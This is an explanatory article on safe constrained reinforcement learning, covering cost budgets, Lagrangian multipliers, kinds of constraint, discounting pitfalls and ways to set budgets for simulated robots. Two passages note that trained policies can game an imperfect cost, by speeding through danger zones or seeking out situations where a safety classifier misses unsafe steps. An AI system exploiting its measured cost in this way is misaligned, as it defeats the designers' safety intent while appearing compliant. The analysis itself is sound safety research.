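# Setting safety cost budgets and evaluating constrained reinforcement learning under perturbation

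## Costs, budgets and constrained policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour behaviour that earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts unsafe events, and a limit on that cost, called the cost budget. The training algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within the budget. Most experiments use simulated robots, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also lists autonomous driving, healthcare and the training of language models, where the aim is to prevent harmful answers without losing helpful ones.

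Anyone who uses constrained reinforcement learning has to decide how high to set the safety cost budget and check whether a robot that stayed within it in simulation still does so on a slippery floor or with a noisy sensor. One small example can introduce most of the precise terms needed for both tasks.

### A robot in a cluttered room

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which a robot must complete a task without running into things. One of the robots, Car, has two independently driven wheels. In one task, it must drive to a goal across a floor with danger zones and fragile vases.

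The agent is the program that drives Car. At each time step it receives readings from motion sensors and from a simulated lidar, which detects nearby objects, and it picks an action, which sets the two wheels. Its policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In practice the policy is a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, and the simulator rearranges the room before each new episode. The agent's reward is a bonus for moving towards the goal, plus another for reaching it, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. The cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. An episode's total cost is the number of unsafe steps, so the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

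Increasing the return can also increase the cost, since the quickest way to the goal may run through a danger zone. Algorithms that ignored the cost earned high returns in these rooms by behaving unsafely.

The standard formal model of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. ("Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.) The constrained version adds one or more cost functions and a budget for each. With a single cost, the problem is:

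maximise J_r(π) = E_π[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

subject to J_c(π) = E_π[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

E_π averages over the randomness in the starting layout, the policy's choices, and the environment's responses. J_r(π) is thus the expected return and J_c(π) the expected total cost. A policy that satisfies the constraint in the second line is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. The human designer has to choose the threshold d, because the mathematics does not determine it and Safety Gym provides a cost signal but no threshold.

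Even when a paper states d, its meaning depends on how costs are summed. Many papers multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less. Suppose Car is unsafe on one step in forty, evenly through the episode, for a plain total of 25. With γ = 0.99 its discounted total is about 2.5, so a budget of 25 would be ten times as lenient on the discounted sum as on the plain one. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster benchmark in the Safety Gym tradition, writes its constraint with discounting but calls a policy safe when its undiscounted episode cost stays below 25. This is reasonable, but readers comparing budgets across papers have to check which sum each one uses.

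### Why a budget and not a penalty

An obvious alternative to a constraint is to choose a weight w, subtract w times the cost from the reward, and train on the result with any ordinary algorithm. Researchers still use this method as a baseline, which CRAX calls PPOCost.

Ray and colleagues had two objections to a fixed penalty weight. The first is that the designer has no checkable way to convert a desired level of safety into the right weight. The designer may want at most 25 unsafe steps per episode, but has to choose a value of w and run training to find out how many that value produces. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if w is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine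 in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Their second objection is that a fixed weight takes no account of a requirement to be safe during training, although it may well produce a robot that is safe once training has finished. This matters little in a simulator, but it matters a good deal when the robot trains on a real factory floor.

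The first objection is stronger than it looks, because sometimes the right weight does not exist. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. Here cos x can be read as lost performance and sin x as cost. The correct answer is x = arcsin ε, which spends the whole budget. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty, the function to minimise becomes cos x + w sin x. For any positive w this function is concave across the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. When w is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1 and exceeds the budget. When w is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the cost is zero but performance is as bad as it can be. At w = 1 the two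 endpoints tie. Someone tuning w by hand would therefore see the solution jump from one endpoint to the other without ever reaching the correct answer.

Even when a workable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. The same paper describes a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights tested, which spanned six orders of magnitude, met the target. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for an adaptive weight of the kind described below, 15 met it. At the target, the adaptive version reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might well have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. The task is also a small classification problem and doesn't involve a robot, so the exact score should not be taken too seriously.

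In reinforcement learning, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can induce. The example supports stating the requirement as a constraint. However, the paper also lists classical primal-dual methods, which adjust the weight during training and are the most popular way of solving the constrained problem, among those that fail on such problems. Ramirez and colleagues report a similar result for their cosine example, where the plain adaptive method does not converge without damping.

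A more basic criticism of constrained reinforcement learning is that constraints only move the problem of specifying the user's intention somewhere else. Much of the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its user intends, lies in writing down that intention without mistakes. A constraint needs a cost function, which somebody also has to write, and an error in it can produce an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward can.

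Ray and colleagues reply that the usual remedy, learning a reward function from human judgements, can also be used to learn a cost function. They also conjecture that specifying what an agent should not do separately from what it should do makes the prohibitions easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling widgets is of little help in assembling doodads, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

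I think the first part of this reply is correct and also accepts the critics' premise.

Someone still has to write or learn the cost function, and a function that omits a hazard yields a policy that satisfies the cost constraint but is not safe. The conjecture about reuse may be right, but none of the paper's experiments tests it.

The threshold itself also needs justification. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. This argument fits a speed limit well but fits collisions with people rather badly, because preventing one more collision always matters. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the more natural choice where no clear threshold exists.

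### How a Lagrangian method works

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to keep the penalty but let the algorithm set its weight. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the method combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L large and the multiplier that makes it small. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and L can be made as small as one likes by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the smallest L comes from λ = 0, and only the return counts. Training approaches this balance by repeating four steps:

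1. Run the current policy and collect episodes. For Car, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, which is 30 episodes.
2. Average the episode costs and compare the result with d. Say the average is 45 and d is 25, a gap of 20.
3. Adjust the multiplier: the new λ is max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d)), where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01, a multiplier of 0.5 rises to 0.7.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward.

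The third step affects the fourth. A shortcut that earns 0.6 in reward but involves one unsafe step was worth 0.1 when λ was 0.5. At 0.7 it is worth −0.1, so the update pushes the policy away from it. If the next batch is under budget, λ falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ stays constant.

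Ray and colleagues added the method to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the result with PPO alone on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. On average, the constrained version's excess over the budget was 2.6% of plain PPO's, and its return was 24% of plain PPO's. With Doggo, a four-legged robot that is hard to control even without obstacles, the normalised return was 0.0, which shows that a policy can meet its budget without being useful.

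The method is weaker on the second original objection, safety during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why by treating λ as a controller. The update in step 3 adds up past gaps, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising as long as cost is above d, so it peaks just when cost has come back down to d. The penalty is then too heavy, and the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls for as long as cost is below d, and reaches its lowest point just as cost rises through d again. As a result, cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Convergence proofs do little to help here, because they have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, so many policies can exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019)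 concludes that the method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the update, one responding to the size of the current gap and the other to how fast the cost is changing. These damped the oscillation and sharply reduced violations in their Doggo example. Oscillation remains a problem, though. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats both earlier updates as special cases of it; its tests are all in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to assign a separate multiplier to each state, and finds that the network makes the oscillation worse unless the training procedure corrects for it.

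### What a limit can limit

So far the budget has applied to an average. Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes. The cost is 0 in 90 of them and 250 in the other 10, where the robot gets stuck in a danger zone. We treat these frequencies as the true probabilities and write Z for the total cost of an episode.

The expected-cost limit is the one from the constrained Markov decision process:

E[Z] ≤ d

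The mean is (90 × 0 + 10 × 250) / 100 = 25. The policy meets a budget of 25 exactly, although one episode in ten costs ten times that much. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expected-cost constraint guarantees nothing about any single run. The constraint does limit how often costly runs occur. Because costs cannot be negative, a mean of 25 allows at most 10% of episodes to cost 250 or more, and this example reaches that limit.

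Averages like this one are also hard to measure. With a batch of 30 episodes from this policy, the estimated mean would typically be off by about 14, more than half the budget. About 4% of batches would contain no bad episodes, and a Lagrangian method would lower λ after such a batch.

A chance constraint limits how often the total exceeds some level C:

P(Z > C) ≤ δ

With C = 25, the policy passes at δ = 0.1 but fails at δ = 0.05. The result doesn't depend on how far the bad episodes exceed C, so it would be the same if they cost 26 or 900. A stricter constraint, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. In the example, that probability is also 10%.

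Designers can enforce a joint chance constraint by limiting expected cost, but only crudely. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below δ also keeps the probability at or below δ. Wachi and colleagues prove this in their survey, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of it for humanoid and flying robots. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit. To guarantee at most a 10% chance of an unsafe step this way, the budget would have to be 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. The example policy averages 25, which is 250 times that budget, although its chance of an unsafe step is exactly the 10% allowed.

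Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, asks how bad the bad episodes are. It is the average cost of the worst share of episodes, 1 − α of them. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for limits of this kind and for chance constraints. The limit is:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d

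For α = 0.9, the formula gives 250 in the example, the average of the worst tenth of episodes, so the policy is far over a budget of 25. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes CVaR in words, as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the value at risk, which is the smallest z such that P(Z ≤ z) is at least α. Here that z is 0, because 90% of episodes cost nothing. Every episode is at or above 0, so the verbal definition gives 25, the mean over all episodes. The two definitions agree when costs vary smoothly but differ when many episodes tie at zero. Such ties are common for a robot that is usually safe, so the formula is worth using. Ray and colleagues use α for the fraction of bad episodes, which is 0.1 in this case.

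An almost-sure limit allows no exceptions:

P(Z ≤ d) = 1

If the constraint must hold with probability one, the example policy fails at any budget below 250. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) motivates this requirement with aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough. Its method gives the policy the unspent part of the budget as an extra input and imposes a penalty once the budget runs out. The penalty is infinite in theory but a large finite number in practice, so the guarantee is approximate. No finite set of test episodes could confirm that a policy stays within budget with probability one.

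Per-step limits drop the total and constrain each moment t, either on average or without exception:

E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t, or P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t

Episode totals are not enough to check the first of these. If the 250 unsafe steps in a bad episode are spread evenly over its 1,000 steps, the average cost across episodes is 0.025 at each step, which meets a limit of 0.025 throughout. If they all fall in the first 250 steps, the total is the same, but the average at each of those steps is 0.1, four times the limit. Under the second version, when cost is either 0 or 1, any limit below 1 forbids unsafe steps altogether.

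Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability one usually give safer policies and lower reward, and they say the choice of limit depends on the application. Tomilin and colleagues describe a limit on the expected total cost as the most widely adopted form. A published claim that a policy is within budget therefore usually doesn't rule out the 10 bad episodes above.

J_c depends on both the policy and the environment, so a change in friction or a faulty sensor can raise the cost of an unchanged policy. Training adjusts λ using only the environments it includes, usually just the nominal (unaltered) one. Once training stops, no further updates bring the cost back under d.

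## How the size of a cost budget is chosen

### The convention of 25

In 2019, Ray and colleagues set the cost budget d to 25 in every constrained run on Safety Gym and gave no reason for the number. Tomilin and colleagues kept it in 2026 as the default for all eight tasks in CRAX. Reusing the budget makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it is not evidence that 25 unsafe steps are acceptable.

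In Safety Gym, the budget lets a robot spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues combined all hazards into a single constraint, with a cost of 1 for any step that includes an unsafe interaction, whatever its source. In the harder button-pressing tasks, the robot has to avoid danger zones, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Twenty-five steps use up the budget whether the robot spends them at the edge of a danger zone or in contact with a gremlin. The simulator also reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, so a designer who worried more about gremlins could set a smaller budget for them alone.

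The length of the episode matters too. CRAX applies the same 25 to episodes of between 200 and 2,000 steps, and its robots act at different speeds. If each unsafe step costs 1, the budget allows the following:

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | Duration of a step | Unsafe share allowed | Unsafe time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach (a two-link arm reaches past hazards) | 200 | 0.02 s | 12.5% | 0.5 s |
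| Spider Lift (a six-legged robot walks with some feet raised) | 500 | 0.05 s | 5% | 1.25 s |
| Point Goal (a simple robot drives to goals) | 1,000 | 0.008 s | 2.5% | 0.2 s |
| Humanoid Velocity (a two-legged robot obeys a speed limit) | 2,000 | 0.015 s | 1.25% | 0.375 s |

The unsafe share varies tenfold from the top row to the bottom. In some other CRAX tasks, a budget of 25 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of unsafe steps. Humanoid Height has a low virtual ceiling, and the cost of a step grows with how far the robot rises above it, so many slight violations can add up to the same total cost as a few large ones.

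### The discounting trap

Discounting can change a budget by far more than that. When Car is unsafe on one step in forty, its average cost is 0.025 per step, and discounting at 0.99 turns its plain total of 25 into a geometric series:

0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) = 0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on 1,000 steps sum to (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), which is almost exactly 100 because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. A designer who wants to allow a steady 2.5% of unsafe steps therefore has to set a discounted budget of 2.5 instead of 25.

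The conversion holds only if the cost is steady. If the robot is unsafe on exactly 25 steps, the discounted total is about 22 when those are the first 25 steps and about 0.001 when they are the last 25. A robot could stay safe for 367 steps, behave unsafely on all of the remaining 633, and still meet a discounted budget of 2.5. Discounting is harder to justify for collisions than for money, because a payment next year is worth less than one today, but a collision at the end of a shift is not clearly less serious than one at the start.

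Published budgets are easy to misread for this reason. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) train policies to cope with altered physics. They write the constraint on the discounted total cost and set a budget of 100, for tasks with 1,000 steps and a cost of 0 or 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, even a policy that was unsafe on every step would have a discounted total just under 100, so no policy could exceed the budget. Yet ordinary constrained policies exceeded it in about half of the tests, so the 100 must not be a limit on that discounted total. If it is a limit on the undiscounted total, it allows unsafe behaviour on 10% of steps, four times the Safety Gym share.

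*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses thresholds that look far stricter, at 0.115 for a cart that swings up a pole and 0.1 for a walking robot, again over 1,000 steps. The paper's formulas limit the discounted total cost. If costs are 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a discounted limit of 0.115 allows a steady rate of about one unsafe step per episode. If 0.115 is instead an average cost per step, it allows 115 unsafe steps per episode, about a hundred times as many.

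### Budgets fitted to an agent

A benchmark designer can also base limits on how agents behave. In CRAX's Velocity tasks, a step is unsafe when the robot exceeds a speed limit, which is a percentage of the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. Tomilin and colleagues set it to 100% at Level 1, 75% at Level 2 and 50% at Level 3. The limits are 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 0.74, 0.56 and 0.37 metres per second for Hopper, which has one leg.

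Lowering the speed limit tightens the constraint just as lowering d would, even though d stays at 25, because the limit is part of the cost function. Suppose Ant exceeds 2.62 metres per second on 10 steps of an episode, 1.97 on 60 and 1.31 on 400. The episode's cost is then 10 at Level 1, 60 at Level 2 and 400 at Level 3, and only the first is within budget. The Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks used by both Mankowitz and colleagues and Queeney and Benosman, has a similar setting called the safety coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values make the constraints harder to satisfy. Because the threshold alone doesn't determine how strict a constraint is, Mankowitz and colleagues specify a task by both numbers, such as a coefficient of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.115.

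Setting limits to suit the agent is a sensible way to build a benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues wanted tasks that current methods could make some progress on but not solve immediately. Basing the limit on a fraction of the robot's own speed is a reasonable way to create such tasks for robots with very different bodies. If two algorithms are tested with the same cost function and budget, the results also show which one loses less reward by staying within the budget.

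A speed limit set in proportion to a robot's unconstrained speed would be a poor way to protect people nearby. Ant's limit is 3.5 times Hopper's only because Ant is faster, so at equal mass Ant could hit someone with about 12.5 times the kinetic energy and still comply. If a better training algorithm doubled Ant's unconstrained speed, the same rule would double the limit, although people would be just as easily injured as before. Meeting such a budget shows that a policy can limit its speed, but not that the speed is safe, because the limit was set without using any information about injuries.

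### From a tolerated risk to d

The alternative is to base the budget on a requirement outside the simulator. Physical units help, but they are not enough. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) sets one budget in centimetres and the other in kelvin-hours (degrees multiplied by hours). In the first test, a supervising program receives a simulated drone's starting state and payload, then selects one of six ready-made controllers to bring the drone to a height of 1 metre. Fast controllers track the target well but overshoot it. The cost is the overshoot, which may average at most 1.75 cm. In the second test, the program receives a weather forecast and selects one of eight thermostat schedules for a building. The cost is the time the temperature spends outside 21–25.5 °C, weighted by how far outside it is, and the budget is 10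 kelvin-hours per day. The program makes one choice per episode, which is a simpler problem than full reinforcement learning.

These budgets are easy to understand, so anyone can debate them. Ten kelvin-hours, for example, means one degree too cold for ten hours or five degrees too cold for two. Pandit and colleagues say that the design of the task sets the range of meaningful budgets, and they pick both values from within that range rather than deriving them from a building standard or a flight rule.

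An outside requirement can make the average the wrong quantity to limit. For example, a drone's owner might have a shelf 5 cm above the target height and accept a collision in at most 1% of flights. Overshoot cannot be negative, so the probability of overshooting by 5 cm or more is at most the average overshoot divided by 5 cm. At the published budget of 1.75 cm, that bound is 35%. Guaranteeing 1% through the average alone would require a budget of 0.05 cm, but no choice among the six controllers brings the average below about 0.44 cm. The owner should instead use a cost function that equals 1 for a flight that reaches the shelf and 0 for any other, with a budget of d = 0.01. That budget may be achievable even though 0.05 cm is not.

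Converting a tolerated accident rate into a cost budget takes more arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, the operator of a warehouse robot accepts an average of one collision with a person per 10,000 hours of driving. The robot chooses an action every 0.05 seconds, and an episode has 1,000 steps.

1. An episode lasts 50 seconds, so there are 72 episodes in an hour and 720,000 in 10,000 hours.
2. If the cost is 1 per collision, the budget is d = 1/720,000, or about 0.0000014 per episode.
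3. A Lagrangian method with batches of 30 episodes would see a collision about once in 24,000 batches at that rate. In nearly all batches the measured cost would be zero, and the multiplier would have nothing to respond to.
4. The designer therefore counts something more common that tends to come before a collision, such as a step in a danger zone. If a fraction q of those steps ends in a collision, the budget becomes d = 1/(720,000 × q).

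If q is one in 100,000, the budget is about 0.14 danger-zone steps per episode. The conventional budget of 25 allows 18 million danger-zone steps in 10,000 hours, so it meets the requirement only if at most one such step in 18 million ends in a collision.

The weak point is q, which has to be estimated from accident records or experiments and depends on the policy. A robot that speeds through danger zones to keep its step count low may spend fewer steps there and hit more people. Training encourages this behavior because the algorithm reduces only the cost it can measure. A designer who uses a stand-in cost should re-estimate q on the trained policy and then recalculate d.

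Checking the original requirement also takes much longer outside a simulator. Even with no collisions, a tester needs roughly 2.2 million episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 720,000. That would take a real robot 30,000 hours, or over three years of continuous driving. A simulator would take about 36 minutes at the million or so steps per second that Tomilin and colleagues report for CRAX's fastest tasks, but the result is useful only if the simulator models collisions accurately.

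Tomilin and colleagues mention nuclear reactor control as a domain with no margin for error, which would mean a budget of d = 0. Because costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability one. Zero is therefore the only budget at which a limit on the average cost also limits the cost of every run.

### Costs learned from people

Nobody can write down a formula for some costs, such as those for harmful answers from a language model or rude driving. Ray and colleagues suggest using Safety Gym to test constraints whose costs are learned from human data. A learned cost still needs a limit, which depends on how people gave the data.

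The simplest data are labels. People mark situations as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns to imitate them. The budget then applies to the classifier's count of unsafe steps, which may be far from the true count. If a classifier misses 10% of unsafe steps and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe ones, its expected count in a 1,000-step episode with u truly unsafe steps is 0.9u + 0.02 × (1,000 − u). A budget of 25 then allows fewer than six truly unsafe steps, because false alarms account for about 20 of the 25. With a classifier that misses half of all unsafe steps and never raises a false alarm, the same budget would allow 50. These calculations also assume that the error rates stay the same during training. If a policy earns more reward in situations where the classifier misses unsafe steps, it will tend to go there, and the miss rate will rise.

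Comparisons are often easier to collect than labels. Annotators read two answers and say which is more harmful. A standard model gives each answer x a score C(x) and sets the probability that annotators judge answer A more harmful than answer B to

1 / (1 + exp(−(C(A) − C(B))))

Comparisons alone cannot determine a cost budget, however many there are, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the same comparisons are consistent with an average harm of 2 or 12. A limit of 5 would allow the first but not the second.

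Adding safe-or-unsafe labels solves this problem, since the designer can place zero at the point where annotators are equally likely to call an answer safe or unsafe. But scores can then be negative, so an average limit of zero lets six very harmless answers, each scoring −1, offset one that scores 6. Replacing every negative score with zero prevents this and restores the non-negative cost that the rest of the theory assumes. However, an average limit of zero then allows no positive scores, so the designer again has to choose a limit above zero.

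The budget d can be estimated from demonstrations. Suppose the cost function is known, and a set of careful human drivers average a cost of 4 per trip. If their driving was acceptable, the true limit is at least 4, but it could be as high as 40. The data determine d only if the drivers were getting as much reward as the true limit allowed, so that driving any faster would have exceeded it. Careful people usually leave some margin, so a budget set to their average cost will probably be stricter than necessary, which is a better error for a safety limit than being too loose.

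### Budgets that are too tight or too loose

However the budget d is chosen, it must be high enough for some policy to meet and low enough to affect which policy is best. If d is too low, the problem has no solution. A Lagrangian method will still run, but the measured cost stays above d, so the multiplier rises without limit after every batch and the reward has less and less influence on the policy. If d is too high, the policy that earns the most reward already meets the budget, so the multiplier falls to zero and the run becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

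Pandit and colleagues could calculate both ends of the range for their drone, because it has only six controllers and 600 starting states. Picking the controller with the smallest expected overshoot in every situation gives the lower end, about 0.44 cm. Ignoring the constraint gives the upper end, about 2.0 cm. Their budget of 1.75 cm is close to the upper end, so the constraint is loose. For the building, the range runs from about 0.01 to 34.9 kelvin-hours per day, so almost any positive budget is feasible.

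Feasibility also depends on whether the budget must hold on average or in every situation. An average budget lets the drone overshoot more with an awkward payload if it overshoots less with an easy one. If the budget must hold separately for each starting state and payload, some controller or random mixture of controllers has to meet it even in the worst combination. Pandit and colleagues note that in practice this usually requires a known safe fallback controller.

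The possible policies of a neural network can't be listed, so the range of useful budgets has to be found by experiment. A designer can estimate the upper end by training without the constraint and measuring the cost, but the result depends on the algorithm. In CRAX, plain PPO ends under the budget of 25 in three of the 24 combinations of task and level, with costs of 20.2 on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and 15.0 and 21.8 on Walker Pathway (a two-legged robot stepping around hazards) at Levels 1 and 2. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the budget is not binding on the two Level 1 tasks. This holds for PPO, but when they trained SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, on Humanoid Height, its cost went over 25. A budget that does not bind a weak agent may bind a stronger one, so a designer who uses this test should repeat it when the algorithms improve.

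The lower end is harder to set, because failing to find a policy that does the task within a budget does not show that none exists. At Level 3 of Spider Lift, the robot has to walk while keeping four of its six feet off the ground. Plain PPO earns a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9, while five constrained methods finish with costs below 2 and rewards of 0.1 or less. These five policies easily meet the budget, so it is feasible by the formal definition, which does not require the robot to walk. Designers usually want to know whether the robot can walk within the budget, which is unknown here.

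The multiplier has an upper bound that depends on how far the budget is from the lower end. Let λ* be the multiplier at the solution, and suppose that some policy's cost is below the budget by a margin δ > 0 (Slater's condition). Pandit and colleagues minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and scale both loss and cost to lie between 0 and 1. At the solution, the best feasible policy minimises loss + λ* × (cost − budget), and the minimum equals that policy's own loss, so it is at least 0. For the policy with margin δ, the same expression is at most 1 − λ*δ. Therefore 1 − λ*δ ≥ 0, so λ* ≤ 1/δ. As the budget approaches the lower end, δ shrinks and the bound grows without limit. At d = 0, no policy can have a margin, so the bound no longer applies.

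Many algorithms cap the multiplier, and a cap that is too low can keep a run above a feasible budget. Pandit and colleagues tested a cap of 0.1 on the building, where the budget of 10 kelvin-hours needs a multiplier of about 0.31. Discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours for the whole run, although there were schedules that could meet the budget. With a cap of 5 or 10, discomfort settled very close to the budget within about 2,500 days. If a run never gets down to its budget, the budget may be infeasible or the cap may be too low, and the designer should check the cap first.

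### The price of tightening

The multiplier is also useful after training because its value at the solution, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable loss rises as the budget shrinks, or equivalently the reward lost per unit of cost removed. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that the threshold d enters only through the multiplier update and has no effect on the policy-improvement step. Choosing d in effect sets λ*, but its value isn't known beforehand.

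Pandit and colleagues calculated that price at several budgets. The loss is tracking error for the drone and energy use for the building.

| System | Budget | Best achievable loss | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 30 K·h per day | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Building | 10 K·h per day | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 2 K·h per day | 0.127 | 0.34 |

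For the drone, tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm multiplies the best loss by 2.5 and the multiplier by 55. The first quarter of a centimetre adds 0.0085 to the loss, and each of the remaining quarters adds, on average, about four times that amount. For the building, the multiplier hardly changes between 10 and 2 kelvin-hours, so an owner who has accepted the added loss of reaching 10 could go most of the way to 2 with the loss rising at nearly the same rate. The two budgets alone, 1.75 cm and 10 kelvin-hours, don't show that further tightening would soon raise the loss much faster for the drone but not for the building.

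λ* measures how much the loss rises per unit of rescaled cost cut from the budget, so 6.04 is not a rate per centimetre. The published figures imply that one unit of rescaled cost is roughly 21 cm, which puts the rate at about 0.3 units of loss per centimetre when the budget is 0.5 cm and 0.005 when it is 2 cm. Each rate holds only for small changes in the budget. Extending the 2 cm rate down to 0.5 cm predicts an increase in loss of about 0.008, but the true increase is 0.176, more than twenty times as large.

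Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar sweep with neural-network policies. They trained PPOLag, their version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. On a 1,000-step task with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, these budgets allow 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.5% of steps to be unsafe. PPOLag adapted to each budget in all the environments. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than raising it to 35 increased it.

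Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 must reduce the best achievable return by at least as much as raising it from 25 to 35 increases it. Suppose a fair coin toss before each episode decides whether to use the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best for 35. The expected cost is at most 25, and the expected return is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a budget of 25 must do at least as well as this mixture, so the step down to 15 is at least as large as the step up to 35. The direction of the asymmetry was therefore predictable, but its size was not, and it varies with the task.

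PPOLag is not guaranteed to find the best policy, so differences in its reward reflect both the reward given up for safety and the quality of the training. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, it finished CRAX's main experiment with a cost of 6.4 against a budget of 25. That policy would also have met a budget of 15, so any reward lost by tightening the budget to 15 would come from the training. On Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, changing a routine training setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, raised PPOLag's reward from 25.3 to 81.2 while the cost stayed just under 25. A designer who had seen only the first reward figure might have loosened the budget to get more reward, when better tuning would have tripled the reward without a looser budget.

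## Budgets that change during training or use

A cost budget can change during training or use. Some algorithms start with a looser budget than the designer wants and tighten it as the policy learns. Others recalculate the remaining budget at every step of an episode. Some policies take the budget as an input, so a user can change the limit from 10 unsafe steps to 40 without retraining.

### A loose start

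At the start of training, Car drives almost at random. It drives through danger zones and rarely reaches the goal, so its cost is far above 25 and its return is close to zero. The multiplier rises, and the policy can cut its cost fastest by staying out of the cluttered part of the room. The robot then rarely reaches the goal, so the policy has few successes from which to learn a careful route. It now meets its budget but gets almost no return. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe this as getting stuck at an overconservative solution and attribute it to the fixed budget.

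*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot whose goal lies behind obstacles. The robot may settle on a long detour if it has to respect the constraint from the start, but if it can ignore the obstacles at first, it finds the direct path and later learns to adjust that path to avoid them.

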